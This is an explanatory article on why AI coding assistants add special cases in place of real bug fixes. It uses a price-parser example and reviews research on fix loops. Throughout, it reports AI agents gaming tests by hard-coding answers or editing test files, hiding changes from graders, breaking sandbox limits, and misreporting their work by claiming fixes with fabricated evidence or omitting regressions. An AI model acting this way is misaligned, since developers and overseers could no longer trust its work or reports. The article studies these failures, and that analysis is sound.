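# Why AI coding assistants get stuck adding special cases instead of fixing a bug

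## How an assistant fixes a bug, and how special cases pile up

A coding assistant is a language model that writes and edits program code on request. Some assistants work in a chat window, where the programmer pastes code in and copies the answer out. Others are coding agents, which read files, edit them and run commands on their own over many steps. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely GitHub projects have adopted coding agents, defines one as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools and works towards a given goal.

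Programmers use both kinds of assistant to fix bugs, and they have the same complaint about both. The assistant adds a condition for the one input in the bug report and says the bug is fixed. When the programmer says it isn't, the assistant adds another condition, which breaks something else. People disagree about why this happens, but a few lines of code are enough to show how.

### The fix cycle

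When a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the model receives much more than that sentence, because software called the harness sits between the programmer and the model. The harness consists of the model's instructions, its tools, and the rules for what text it gets. Before every step, according to *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), the harness selects the text the model will see, supplies the tools, and determines whether the run may continue. Anthropic describes its product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

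A model's context is all the text it gets when it produces its next output. For a bug fix, the context contains the request, some standing instructions, the files opened so far and the test output. The model responds with either a final message or a tool request, such as a search, an edit or a test run. A program called the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and queries the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing failing tests: run the suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The model searches and reads to find the files and lines where the fix belongs, which is called localization.

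Researchers study this process through trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps on one task. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) split each trajectory into diagnosis, reproduction of the bug, hypothesis and plan, implementation, and verification. When verification failed, they counted a new loop through the same phases.

The model keeps nothing from one step to the next. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small teaching agent with an 18-line Python loop, much of which stores each tool request and its output so that the harness can send the history again. OpenAI's agent Codex works the same way. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, points out that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, and that the user's next message is added at the end. So when the user rejects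 a wrong first fix, the edit and the assistant's message that it worked are both still in the context for the second attempt.

They stay there until the session grows too long. The harness then performs compaction, replacing the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. The user can also make a fresh start by clearing the conversation and beginning again from the problem statement.

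The model also decides when the work is done. Valente's loop ends when the model asks to finish or after a set maximum number of steps. In Codex, a turn ends with a message to the user, and control returns to them. If the model reports at the end of a turn that a bug is fixed, that is its own judgment, based on whatever tests it ran. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the agent as handing back "something it believes works". The user then checks it and writes the next prompt. In a plain chat, the user also does the harness's job by running the code and pasting in the errors.

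### Three rounds on a price parser

A shop has a function that turns a price, typed as text, into a number:

```python
def parse_price(s):
    return float(s.replace(",", "."))
```

The code replaces commas with points because Python's `float` accepts only a point as the decimal mark. It reads the German price "12,50" correctly as 12.5. But the American price "1,299.00" becomes "1.299.00", and `float` raises an error. "1,299" becomes 1.299 with no error, so the shop lists a $1,299 laptop at about $1.30.

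A user reports the crash on "1,299.00". The assistant looks at the failing line, notices that the string has both a comma and a point, and adds a branch that removes the commas from such strings. The reported input now works, and the assistant says the bug is fixed. Next the user reports "1,299", and the assistant adds another branch for strings with one digit, a comma and three digits. The third report comes from a German supplier's list, where the code reads "1.299,00" as 1.299.

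That third bug is partly the assistant's own work. The original function crashed on "1.299,00", whereas the branch from round one strips the comma and returns a wrong price without complaint. The assistant leaves that branch alone and puts a new one above it:

```python
import re

def parse_price(s):
    if re.fullmatch(r"\d\.\d{3},\d{2}", s):   # round 3: "1.299,00"
        return float(s.replace(".", "").replace(",", "."))
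    if "," in s and "." in s:                 # round 1: "1,299.00"
        return float(s.replace(",", ""))
    if re.fullmatch(r"\d,\d{3}", s):          # round 2: "1,299"
        return float(s.replace(",", ""))
    return float(s.replace(",", "."))
```

All three reported strings now come out right, and so does "12,50". If the project's tests consist of these four, every test passes. They are visible tests, meaning that the assistant can see them while it works. To learn whether a solution is general, someone has to keep other tests back, and these are held-out tests. Eight prices that nobody reported can play that part here:

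| Input | Intended price | Original function | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0,99" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "1,459" (euros per litre of petrol) | 1.459 | 1.459 | **1459** |
| "12,999.00" | 12999 | **crash** | 12999 |
| "12,999" (American) | 12999 | **12.999** | **12.999** |
| "1.299" (German) | 1299 | **1.299** | **1.299** |
| "1,299,000" | 1299000 | **crash** | **crash** |
| "12.999,00" | 12999 | **crash** | **12.999** |
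| "1.299.000,00" | 1299000 | **crash** | **crash** |

After the third fix, the function still fails on six of the eight inputs, as many as before the first. (The count depends on the list, which is hand-picked.) Four of the original failures were crashes and two were wrong prices. Now two are crashes and four are wrong prices, which is arguably worse for the shop because a wrong price doesn't trigger an error.

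The petrol price is a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. Regressions arise the same way in real projects. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe an agent, SWE-agent, fixing a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint was failing to skip files that users had told it to ignore. The agent reasoned correctly about the problem, but its first edit made Pylint ignore every file.

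Special-casing means adding code for particular inputs or tests when the problem calls for a general solution, as the assistant did with the price parser. The extreme form is hard-coding, where the code returns the expected answer directly, as in `if s == "1,299": return 1299.0`. The branches above are a little broader, and a hurried reviewer could easily mistake them for a real fix.

### Why another branch cannot help

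The root cause of a bug is the fault that produces the whole class of wrong results, not only the reported one. In the price parser, the fault is that the function receives the price as a string but not the number format it was written in. "1,299" means 1299 in an American catalogue and 1.299 at a German petrol pump. Given only the string, the function has to return the same number for both, so one answer will be wrong. A longer pattern or more branches would only move the error from one group of users to another.

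The blog post *Formatting numbers for machines and mortals* makes the same point with 20,350 and 20.350, and lists clues outside the string that can resolve the ambiguity: the language of the surrounding text, the column header, and other numbers in the same file. (Larger numbers such as "123,456" are ambiguous too, although the post limits the problem to numbers between 1,000 and 99,999.) Established software also takes the convention from outside the string. In awk, a text-processing language, the decimal mark and thousands separator depend on the locale, the system's setting for language and region, as GNU's *Locales Can Influence Conversion* explains.

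The general fix passes the convention in:

```python
def parse_price(s, decimal_mark):
    group_mark = "," if decimal_mark == "." else "."
    return float(s.replace(group_mark, "").replace(decimal_mark, "."))
```

Given the right decimal mark, this version reads all twelve strings correctly, and it is shorter than the version with the branches. But every piece of code that calls `parse_price` must now supply the mark, including code in files that appeared in no error message, such as the routine that imports the German supplier's list. Localization therefore means finding these callers as well as the line that crashed. If the convention appears nowhere in the program, no edit can recover it, and the useful next step is to ask the user.

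The general fix also has a gap: when the decimal mark is set to a point, it reads "12,50" as 1250. Babel, a Python library for reading and printing numbers by locale, does the same by default. Babel's *Numbers and Currencies* shows it correctly reading "1,099" under American settings and "1.099" under German ones as 1099. But the source code in Debian's *numbers.py* removes grouping marks without checking their position, so under American settings "12,50" becomes 1250. The code also has a strict mode that rejects ambiguous numbers. Under German settings, it rejects "30.00" with an error message that suggests "3.000" or "30,00" instead. A price parser should probably do the same.

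### What users call a loop

A fix loop is a run of attempted fixes that repeat, undo or patch one another without removing the root cause. Users tend to describe all of these behaviours as going round in circles, but they look quite different in the code.

Special cases can pile up, as in the price parser, because each fix stays in place and the next one covers a gap it left, so the function keeps growing. Majgaonkar and colleagues found a real example involving SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, which had a bug that gave a wrong answer for a polynomial division. The agent OpenHands wrongly attributed the bug to the handling of symbols. Its fixes caused other errors, less and less related to the original bug, which it patched with extra code. The final patch passed the agent's own test cases but failed the project's unit test for division.

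An assistant can also oscillate, switching the code between two states instead of adding to it. Suppose the petrol station complains that "1,459" now reads as 1459, and the assistant deletes the branch from round two. The shop reports "1,299" again, and the assistant puts the branch back. Each state satisfies one user, which usually means that two requirements conflict because some piece of information is missing.

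Or the assistant may offer the same wrong fix reworded. It could replace `s.replace(",", ".")` with a regular expression that does precisely the same thing, and describe this as a more robust approach. The text of the code changes and its output does not, for any input. Another agent on the SymPy bug, Prometheus, came close to this. It also started from the mistaken idea about symbols, ran into recursion errors, and went through several rounds of reasoning about those errors without ever revising the idea. (These agents date from 2024 and 2025, and ran on models that newer ones have since overtaken.)

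### When a special case is the right fix

SWE-agent solved the SymPy bug by adding a check. The code simplified a calculation by treating it as whole-number arithmetic. The agent's check compared the simplified value with the original and kept the original number type whenever the two were not mathematically identical. The project's own repair was different and relied on more mathematical knowledge. Still, the agent's check applies to any expression whose value the simplification would change, not only the polynomial in the bug report. An added check is therefore not, by itself, a sign that the assistant has avoided fixing the bug.

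A special case belongs in the code when the specification itself contains an exception, because there is no deeper cause to fix. Babel prints 1099.98 US dollars as $1,099.98 but the same amount in yen as ¥1,100, because yen amounts have no decimals. Babel's parser has another such branch for locales that group digits with a special kind of space. If the input contains a different kind of space, the parser treats it as the grouping mark, which is probably what the writer meant.

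A workable test for a special case is whether someone can state its condition as a rule about the subject matter without mentioning the bug report. "Yen amounts have no decimals" passes. "One digit, a comma and three digits always means thousands" sounds like a rule, but it fails for petrol, because petrol prices can have three decimal places. A special case is evasive if its only justification is that somebody reported that input. A programmer may still want a narrow patch an hour before a release, and an assistant can write one without being evasive as long as it describes the patch as a stopgap and doesn't claim the bug is fixed.

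### Five proposed causes

There are five proposed explanations for why an assistant that can write the general fix piles up special cases instead. The first is reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the model is scored on passing tests, it may learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure while missing its purpose. Second, earlier failed attempts in the context may lead the model to repeat them or build on them. Third, the project may be so large or tangled that the assistant never finds the root cause and repairs the symptom it can see. Fourth, a user who insists that the bug is still there may push the assistant into another edit when it should investigate, ask or disagree. Fifth, the cause may be a new version of the model or the tool. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes that a harness update can change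 an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

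## What has been observed, and how often

Programmers' complaints show that these patterns exist, but not how common they are. To estimate that, researchers have mostly read trajectories and sorted the failed ones into categories, and have occasionally run experiments. Most of the percentages they report are shares of failures or of wrong patches, so they don't give the chance that a particular request will go wrong. None of the figures measures how often a complete sequence of reports and branches like the one in the price parser occurs.

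### A branch for the reported input

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting special cases. It tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs in Java projects, each with the developers' own repair and test suite. The models had no tools, so they couldn't run code, and they answered each request once. They were competitive when the experiments began in November 2025, but newer models have since overtaken them.

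The models also received exactly the functions that the developers had changed, so they never had to search a project for the right file. In the baseline setting they saw nothing else. In three other settings they also saw tests and, besides repairing the bug, had to identify the tests that expose it, predict which lines the tests would execute, or write more tests. Depending on the model and setting, patches passed the developers' whole test suite for 21.0% (DeepSeek-R1, baseline) to 55.9% (GPT-5, predicting lines) of bugs.

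Two annotators also compared 812 sampled results from the three settings with the developers' repairs. They found what Cai and colleagues call a repair hallucination in 590 of them, or 72.7%. The term is broader than it sounds. It covers patches that don't compile, patches that fail a test, and patches that pass every test but depart from what the developers' repair was meant to do. "Wrong patch" is a fair translation. Added up over models and settings, the 590 divide as follows:

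| Category | Patches | Share of wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect causal localization (changes code that isn't the cause) | 271 | 45.9% |
| Incorrect repair strategy (relevant code, wrong kind of fix) | 109 | 18.5% |
| Reference to a method, variable or class that doesn't exist | 65 | 11.0% |
| Partial repair (fixes only some of the places or cases) | 52 | 8.8% |
| Incorrect boundary check (condition wrong, too broad or too narrow) | 20 | 3.4% |
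| Incorrect use of an existing function or library | 15 | 2.5% |
| Extraneous conditional logic | 14 | 2.4% |
| Syntax or structural error | 14 | 2.4% |
| Test-specific heuristic overfitting | 12 | 2.0% |
| Missing import or dependency | 11 | 1.9% |
| Others | 7 | 1.2% |

Two of the small categories concern special cases. One is extraneous conditional logic, where the patch changes the right part of the code in roughly the right way but adds guards or special cases that the developers' fix did not need. For one bug in a JavaScript compiler, the developers added a case that does nothing for one kind of token, and GPT-5 added that case plus an unnecessary one for a second kind. The extra case was not a branch for the reported input.

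Test-specific heuristic overfitting resembles the price parser case much more closely. In a charting library, copying a time series failed when the series was empty, because the code tried to copy items 0 to -1. The developers rewrote the method to copy the underlying list. Claude kept the old copying routine and added a special case for empty series, and its patch passes every test the developers wrote.

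Together the two categories contain 26 patches, or 4.4% of the wrong ones. This probably underestimates special-casing, because the extraneous conditional logic category only covers patches that change the right place. A branch in the wrong place counts as incorrect causal localization, by far the largest group with 271 patches, and the published counts don't include how many of those are special cases. The first branch in the price parser could easily have been counted in that group, since the root cause was the missing number format. The study also used only one answer per request, so it couldn't show branches piling up over several rounds. A coding agent that can run the tests has more chances than these models had, both to find the cause and to fit its code to the tests.

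Cai and colleagues also classify 16.38% of the wrong patches, or roughly 97, as overfitting patches, which pass all the developers' tests without properly repairing the bug. This figure is not the rate of special-casing, because a patch can also overfit by handling only half of the cases, setting a condition too broadly or changing the wrong code altogether.

The annotators agreed well before they discussed their differences (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). The sample of 812 is less varied than it appears, because one bug could enter it several times with different sets of tests, and several entries could share a single patch in the setting where models wrote tests. The categories that matter most here contain only 14 and 12 patches, too few for meaningful comparisons between the three models.

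### Edit, error, edit again

The best-known figures on loops suggest that they have become much rarer. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that sets up software projects so that they compile and run their tests. They used it to turn GitHub issues into 1,077 repair tasks in languages such as Java, Rust and C++, plus 65 for Windows. They then tested coding agents on these tasks with six models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and sorted the failed attempts into categories. Less than 4% of the failures were loops in which the agent edits the code, gets an error, edits again and gets another error. They report that the original SWE-agent paper put the figure at 23.4% for GPT-4.

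The comparison is rough because SWE-agent's original trial used issues from Python projects, whereas most of the new tasks are in other languages, and the mix of tasks strongly affects the share of each type of failure. Li and colleagues found that failures to run the code or reproduce the bug made up a much larger share on Windows than on Linux, while the share of implementation problems, including overly specific solutions and damage to working features, was significantly smaller. They suggest that the Windows edits were easier, often only requiring agents to adapt file paths in code that already worked on Linux. Loops could likewise make up a smaller share of failures just because agents fail more often for other reasons.

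The labels are another weak point. People studied 100 failed trajectories to draw up the categories, and GPT-5.2 then classified all the failures. Li and colleagues report that the model's labels and the manual ones differ by no more than 20%. If they mean percentage points, the discrepancy could be five times as large as the loop share. "Error" is also vague. It could mean a compiler message or an edit that the tool rejects, and an agent stuck on either has a different problem from one whose user keeps reporting the same bug. A fall from 23.4% to under 4% still seems too large to come from labelling alone, but I would trust its direction more than its size.

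Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence in *SWE-EVO*. In each of their 48 tasks, an agent must take a Python project from one release to the next, which requires editing about 21 files on average. A small model, GPT-5 mini, gave each unresolved SWE-agent trajectory one main label from a list that included "Stuck in Loop". Looping was more common with o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o than with the newer GPT-5. Over 60% of GPT-5's failures came from misreading the instructions instead. DeepSeek-R1 also got stuck often. No human has yet validated these labels, and Le and colleagues describe them as qualitative diagnostics.

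An agent can also get stuck in a loop without producing an error at every turn, if its edits go through but its diagnosis is wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Failure as a Process*. They collected runs of seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Of 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people read each failed run and decided on the final labels.

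For each failed run they marked the decisive error, meaning the one that determined the eventual failure, and the later point after which the agent never got back on course. They then recorded what the agent mostly did with its remaining steps:

| Main behaviour after that point | Share of failed runs | Share of all remaining steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
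| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem and repeating the same approach, both recognisable as fix loops, together account for 39% of the failed runs and 68% of the steps that agents took after the point of no return. This is about ten times the share in RepoLaunch, but both figures can be right, because Zhao and colleagues didn't require an error after each edit. Their models were also generally older, with runs collected from May 2025 onward. Many of the tasks weren't bug fixes; one asked the agent to set up a shared directory with the right permissions.

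The delay between an error and its first visible sign helps explain why these runs last so long. The median decisive error came at step 7, while the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's directory failed silently at step 2. The agent assumed it had worked, built an entire website in the wrong place, and saw its first error message at step 23. Unverified assumptions like this were the most common trigger, accounting for 30.7% of decisive errors. Outside observers can miss the problem too. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read trajectories only up to a given step, it recognised at most 28.8% of the runs that were already unrecoverable.

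An agent can make several attempts in a row without being stuck in a loop. In 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error, typically within 5 steps, while failed recoveries ran for a median of 12. Successful and failed runs differed more in how agents responded to warnings. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in both, but agents responded to at least one in time in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

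### A rewrite that changes nothing

There is less evidence about edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. It consists of individual cases and one experiment on a related habit. Zhao and colleagues' 15% figure isn't a count of such edits, because it covers repeated unsuccessful strategies of every kind.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that changed the number of results a service returns by default, from 100 to 20,000. It told the user that all the security findings would appear after reloading the page and repeating the search. The change had no effect on the search because the default applied only to requests that didn't specify a limit, and the search page still specified 100. The user tried again at once, and the page still hung.

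*Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents were asked to fix bugs that had already been correctly fixed. An agent that checked first should have found nothing to do and submitted no change, but all four models edited the correct code in more than half of their 50 runs each. Since the bugs were already gone, the agents can't have been responding to a fault they had found, which ordinary bug-fixing runs could not show as clearly. Each model's 50 runs covered only ten tasks, and an unnecessary edit may be harmful or harmless. But the result is a reason not to take an edit as evidence that the assistant has found the cause of a bug.

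### A fix that breaks something else

Li and colleagues found damage to previously working functions in 5.90% of failed runs on their Linux tasks. As with the loops, a model labelled the failures, and the percentage covers only failed runs. It can't be used to estimate the chance that a fix will cause a regression, and it excludes damage that the tests didn't cover. For example, a regression like the one with the petrol price in the price parser would go unnoticed in any project whose tests contain no price with three decimal places.

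Benchmarks differ in how thoroughly they test for such damage. Le and colleagues run an average of 793 tests per task to check that existing behaviour still works, and their partial-progress score is zero if the agent breaks any of these tests. Many real projects have far fewer tests to catch a regression, so developers depend more on what the agent reports.

Those reports can omit regressions that the agent has seen. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had recorded four regressions in the version it delivered but mentioned none of them in its final report. It also reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

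### Announcing a fix that does not work

False announcements of success are perhaps the part of the pattern that annoys developers most. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had done a full review, including running checks, and that all ten items were in place. When the developer tried to add an extra IP address, the program stopped with a database error because the column for those addresses didn't exist.

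An account like this shows in detail what happened, and it is hard to dismiss when it includes the error message. But it can't show how often the same thing happens, because developers are more likely to write up a session that went badly than one in which the assistant fixed the bug on the first try. Developers also seldom rerun the task with another model or in a new conversation, so an account can't establish the cause. A developer who blames the length of the conversation may be right, but the assistant might have failed to fix the bug in a new one too.

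Several studies from 2026 measure false claims, though mostly in tasks other than bug fixing. In Zhao and colleagues' command-line runs, agents fabricated success at some point in 26% of failed runs. The table shows 15% because it lists only each run's main behaviour. In 84% of the cases with fabrication, it began at or after the point of no return, so it was usually a response to a run that had already failed. The definition of fabrication requires made-up evidence, so an agent that mistakenly reports a fix without inventing evidence would not count.

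*Confident and Wrong* gives a more indirect measure for bug fixing itself. GPT-5 submitted a patch in 100% of its runs and solved the problem in 44%. Submitting a patch isn't the same as saying the bug is fixed, but the developer receives it as finished work either way. Because GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, a developer couldn't tell from the fact of submission whether the patch was right.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* classifies 235 claims, or 69.3%, as overstated task success. That percentage is presumably a share of the roughly 339 unfaithful claims the paper collected, so it doesn't measure how common false reports are. In 110 of the 235 claims, the agent described unfinished work as complete. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but the user's pull request was tracking a different branch. In another 71 claims,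 the agent said the code would handle a condition that it didn't handle. An assistant would be making this kind of claim if it added the first branch to the price parser and announced that the function now supports thousands separators.

Rates are available for two other kinds of work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with a list of files to read. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. *AgentSWE* compared what agents said with logs of what they had done. In the tasks that involved editing an existing agent, 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a result contained at least one claim that the logs contradicted.

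In the other parts of AgentSWE, nine final reports made claims that the record didn't support, and all nine said that the work was complete. Another 21 reports said that the work was unfinished or had failed, and the record contradicted none of them. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a developer can usually believe an agent that says it has not fixed the bug, and should check any claim that it has.

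Asking the assistant to write its own test is a weaker check than it looks. Cai and colleagues asked models for tests that fail on the buggy program and pass on the developers' repaired version. Only 30.5% of Claude's tests, 34.6% of DeepSeek's and 48.4% of GPT-5's did both. Annotators examined 185 faulty tests, and the most common fault, found in 46 of them, was leaving out a condition needed to trigger the bug. Such a test passes both before and after the fix, so running it on the old code would expose the problem. That check would not catch nine other tests, which failed on the buggy program and passed on the model's patch. These tests failed on the developers' repair because the model had built the same misunderstanding into both the patch and the test.

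## The view that training for passing tests teaches special-casing

Companies that build coding models train them partly by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with test results as the score. Nobody has to read the code, so a company can score very many attempts. But a passing test doesn't show how the code passed it. On this view, special cases often pass where general solutions fail, so the model learns to write them and keeps doing so when a programmer later asks it to fix a bug.

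### How a reward for passing favours special cases

Suppose, using invented figures, that on a hard task a general solution passes the tests 5% of the time, because the model usually gets some detail wrong, while a special-cased solution passes 90% of the time. Suppose also that the model initially special-cases in only 2% of tries. In 1,000 tries, it writes 980 general solutions, of which 49 pass, and 20 special-cased ones, of which 18 pass. Special-cased solutions make up 2% of the tries but 27% of the passes.

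The simplest way to train on this result is to keep the passing attempts and teach the model to imitate them. The model then special-cases in 27% of attempts in the next round, 87% in the second, and 99% in the third. Each round multiplies the odds of special-casing by 18, which is 90% divided by 5%. Real reinforcement learning usually takes smaller steps and covers many tasks at once, so the change would be slower, but the reward would still favor special-casing.

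The size of that push depends on the task and the tests. On an easy task, where a general solution passes in 95% of tries, special-casing has a slight disadvantage and gradually dies out. Scoring the model on held-out tests also discourages special-casing. If special cases passed those tests in only 1% of tries, each round would divide their odds by five. The push is strongest when no general solution can pass. For example, a test suite might require the price parser to return 1299 for "1,299" and 1.459 for "1,459", even though the function receives only the string. Every attempt that earns a reward would then have to special-case something.

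So far the model has had one try per task, but an agent can usually run the tests several times before it hands in its work. The next table gives the chance that each of three habits ends in a pass, assuming the agent has up to four independent tries and stops as soon as the tests pass.

| Habit | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solutions only, up to four tries | over 99.9% | 18.5% | 59% |
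| A special case straight away, one try | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Up to three general tries, then a special case | over 99.9% | 91.4% | 96% |

The last habit earns the most reward. An agent that acquired it would write general solutions on most tasks, and a user who gave it only easy bugs might never see a special case. The agent would add special cases after honest attempts had failed, when a user is most likely to be annoyed already.

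### Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, published with the model. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, contains the first account by a developer of this behaviour in its own model. The order of events matches the bottom row of the table. The model typically tried several general solutions, ran the tests and debugged when they failed. After repeated failures, it sometimes added special cases for the tests that still failed. Most often it hard-coded the expected values, but sometimes it changed the tests to match its code.

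Anthropic reports that this was most likely when the model couldn't work out a complete solution, when the tests had conflicting requirements, or when some edge cases wouldn't fit into a general approach. The model often labelled the special cases with comments such as "special case for test XYZ". These comments count against the idea that it was trying to deceive anyone, and they make the special cases easy to find with a search.

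Anthropic attributes special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The card gives no rates or comparison with a version of the model trained differently, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Still, Anthropic's automated classifiers found the pattern in training transcripts that outsiders don't have, and a company has little to gain from inventing a fault in its own training.

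User testing had not revealed the problem because, according to Anthropic, it was infrequent in normal use and arose largely after multiple attempts in particular kinds of agent work. Reward hacking of this kind also did not appear in a separate check of the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts. This check offers limited reassurance, since a varied set of prompts would contain few long debugging sessions, if any.

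Before the launch Anthropic changed the training, which it says significantly reduced the behaviour in typical use. For developers who still ran into it, the card recommends adding an instruction to write "robust, general solutions" and avoid special-casing for tests. It also recommends watching for three warning signs:

- a great many rounds of editing and testing on a single file
- comments that suggest code for a particular test
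- unexpected changes to test files.

The comments and the changed test files are fairly specific signs of special-casing, but many rounds on one file also occur when an agent is stuck on a hard bug.

### Later rates, and why they don't form one series

The newest figures measure a behavior related to special-casing, not special-casing itself. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says that in November 2026 Anthropic reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a walled-off environment that the model was supposed to stay inside. Most of the scenarios could not be solved within the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September.

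Two earlier tests are closer to the subject. *Reward Hacking*, a web page summarising Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for coding problems that have no honest solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) quotes results for the previous generation of models from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), on a set of coding tasks prone to reward hacking.

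| Test | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened sandbox (November 2026) | Mythos 5: 39%; Mythos 5.1: 21% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Impossible coding problems (April 2026) | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Same problems, with an instruction against hacking | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Tasks prone to reward hacking, runs a classifier flagged (September 2025) | Sonnet 4: 14% | Sonnet 4.5: 1% |
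| Same tasks, solutions that failed held-out tests | Sonnet 4: 5% | Sonnet 4.5: 1% |

In every row the later model does better than the earlier ones, but results can't be compared across rows because the tests differ. Reward hacking seems to rise from 1% to 45% between September 2025 and April 2026 only because the problems had become impossible. Anthropic changed its alignment tests again for Opus 5.5, and they now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Even results from a single test may need correcting, as when Anthropic (2025) replaced wrong figures for impossible tasks in the Claude 4 system card, first published in May 2025.

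The April figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so they could come from as few as 40 runs. If there were only 40, the two models differed by three runs without the instruction and by seven with it. The same summary shows that developers can't always rely on such instructions. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, an instruction against hacking cut Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

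The sandbox results are better evidence about causes than ordinary coding scores. A model that gets better at programming fails less often, so it has fewer occasions to use a special case even if its habits haven't changed. But most of the sandbox scenarios have no honest solution, so greater skill can't explain much of the fall from 39% to 3.1%. The later models must have been less willing to break the rule, at least under test conditions. In another sandbox evaluation, Opus 5.5 attempted to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases, which Anthropic (2026) attributes to recent changes in training.

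"Under test conditions" is an important qualification because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would produce rates that are too low. Anthropic also looked for internal signs that a model takes its situation for a test and lets this affect a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect of suspecting a test, so nobody can correct the rates for it.

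Training on a score still produces this kind of behaviour. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. The company then gave models records of such sessions and asked them to summarise the work, without asking about the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time, about as often as Opus 5.5 and more often than the other Claude models in the comparison. This rate measures how often the model disclosed hidden changes, not how often models hide them.

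Gabor and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts (2.3%) by OpenAI's GPT-5 at research and software tasks. They also note that OpenAI itself reported reward hacking by an early version of one of its reasoning models, so Anthropic is not the only developer to have seen it.

Results from Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding model, point the other way. Cursor compared models' scores under a standard harness and a stricter one to see how much access to known fixes had raised them. Opus 4.8 at its highest setting passed 91.16% of the tests under the standard harness and 82.03% under the strict one. Cursor concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer and more sophisticated models, although GPT models generally showed smaller gaps. But finding a published fix is a different shortcut from special-casing.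 It takes some skill, and it isn't possible when nobody has fixed the developer's bug yet. Both trends can be real, which is a reason not to treat cheating as one general tendency that rises or falls with each release.

### Tests that outsiders can inspect

Anthropic doesn't publish the tasks behind its rates, and it says little about how its classifiers decide what counts. Gabor and colleagues built EvilGenie, a set of 154 hard programming contest problems, partly to fill this gap. For each problem, the agent gets a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, a script that runs the tests, and the test cases with their expected answers. The agent can open and edit any of these files, and it has ten minutes. The researchers hold out up to 30% of the tests without telling the agent.

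The tests in nine of the problems are themselves faulty. In most of these the tests accept only one of several correct answers, and sometimes the choice is completely arbitrary. On the other 145 problems, three commercial agents produced these results:

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
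| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

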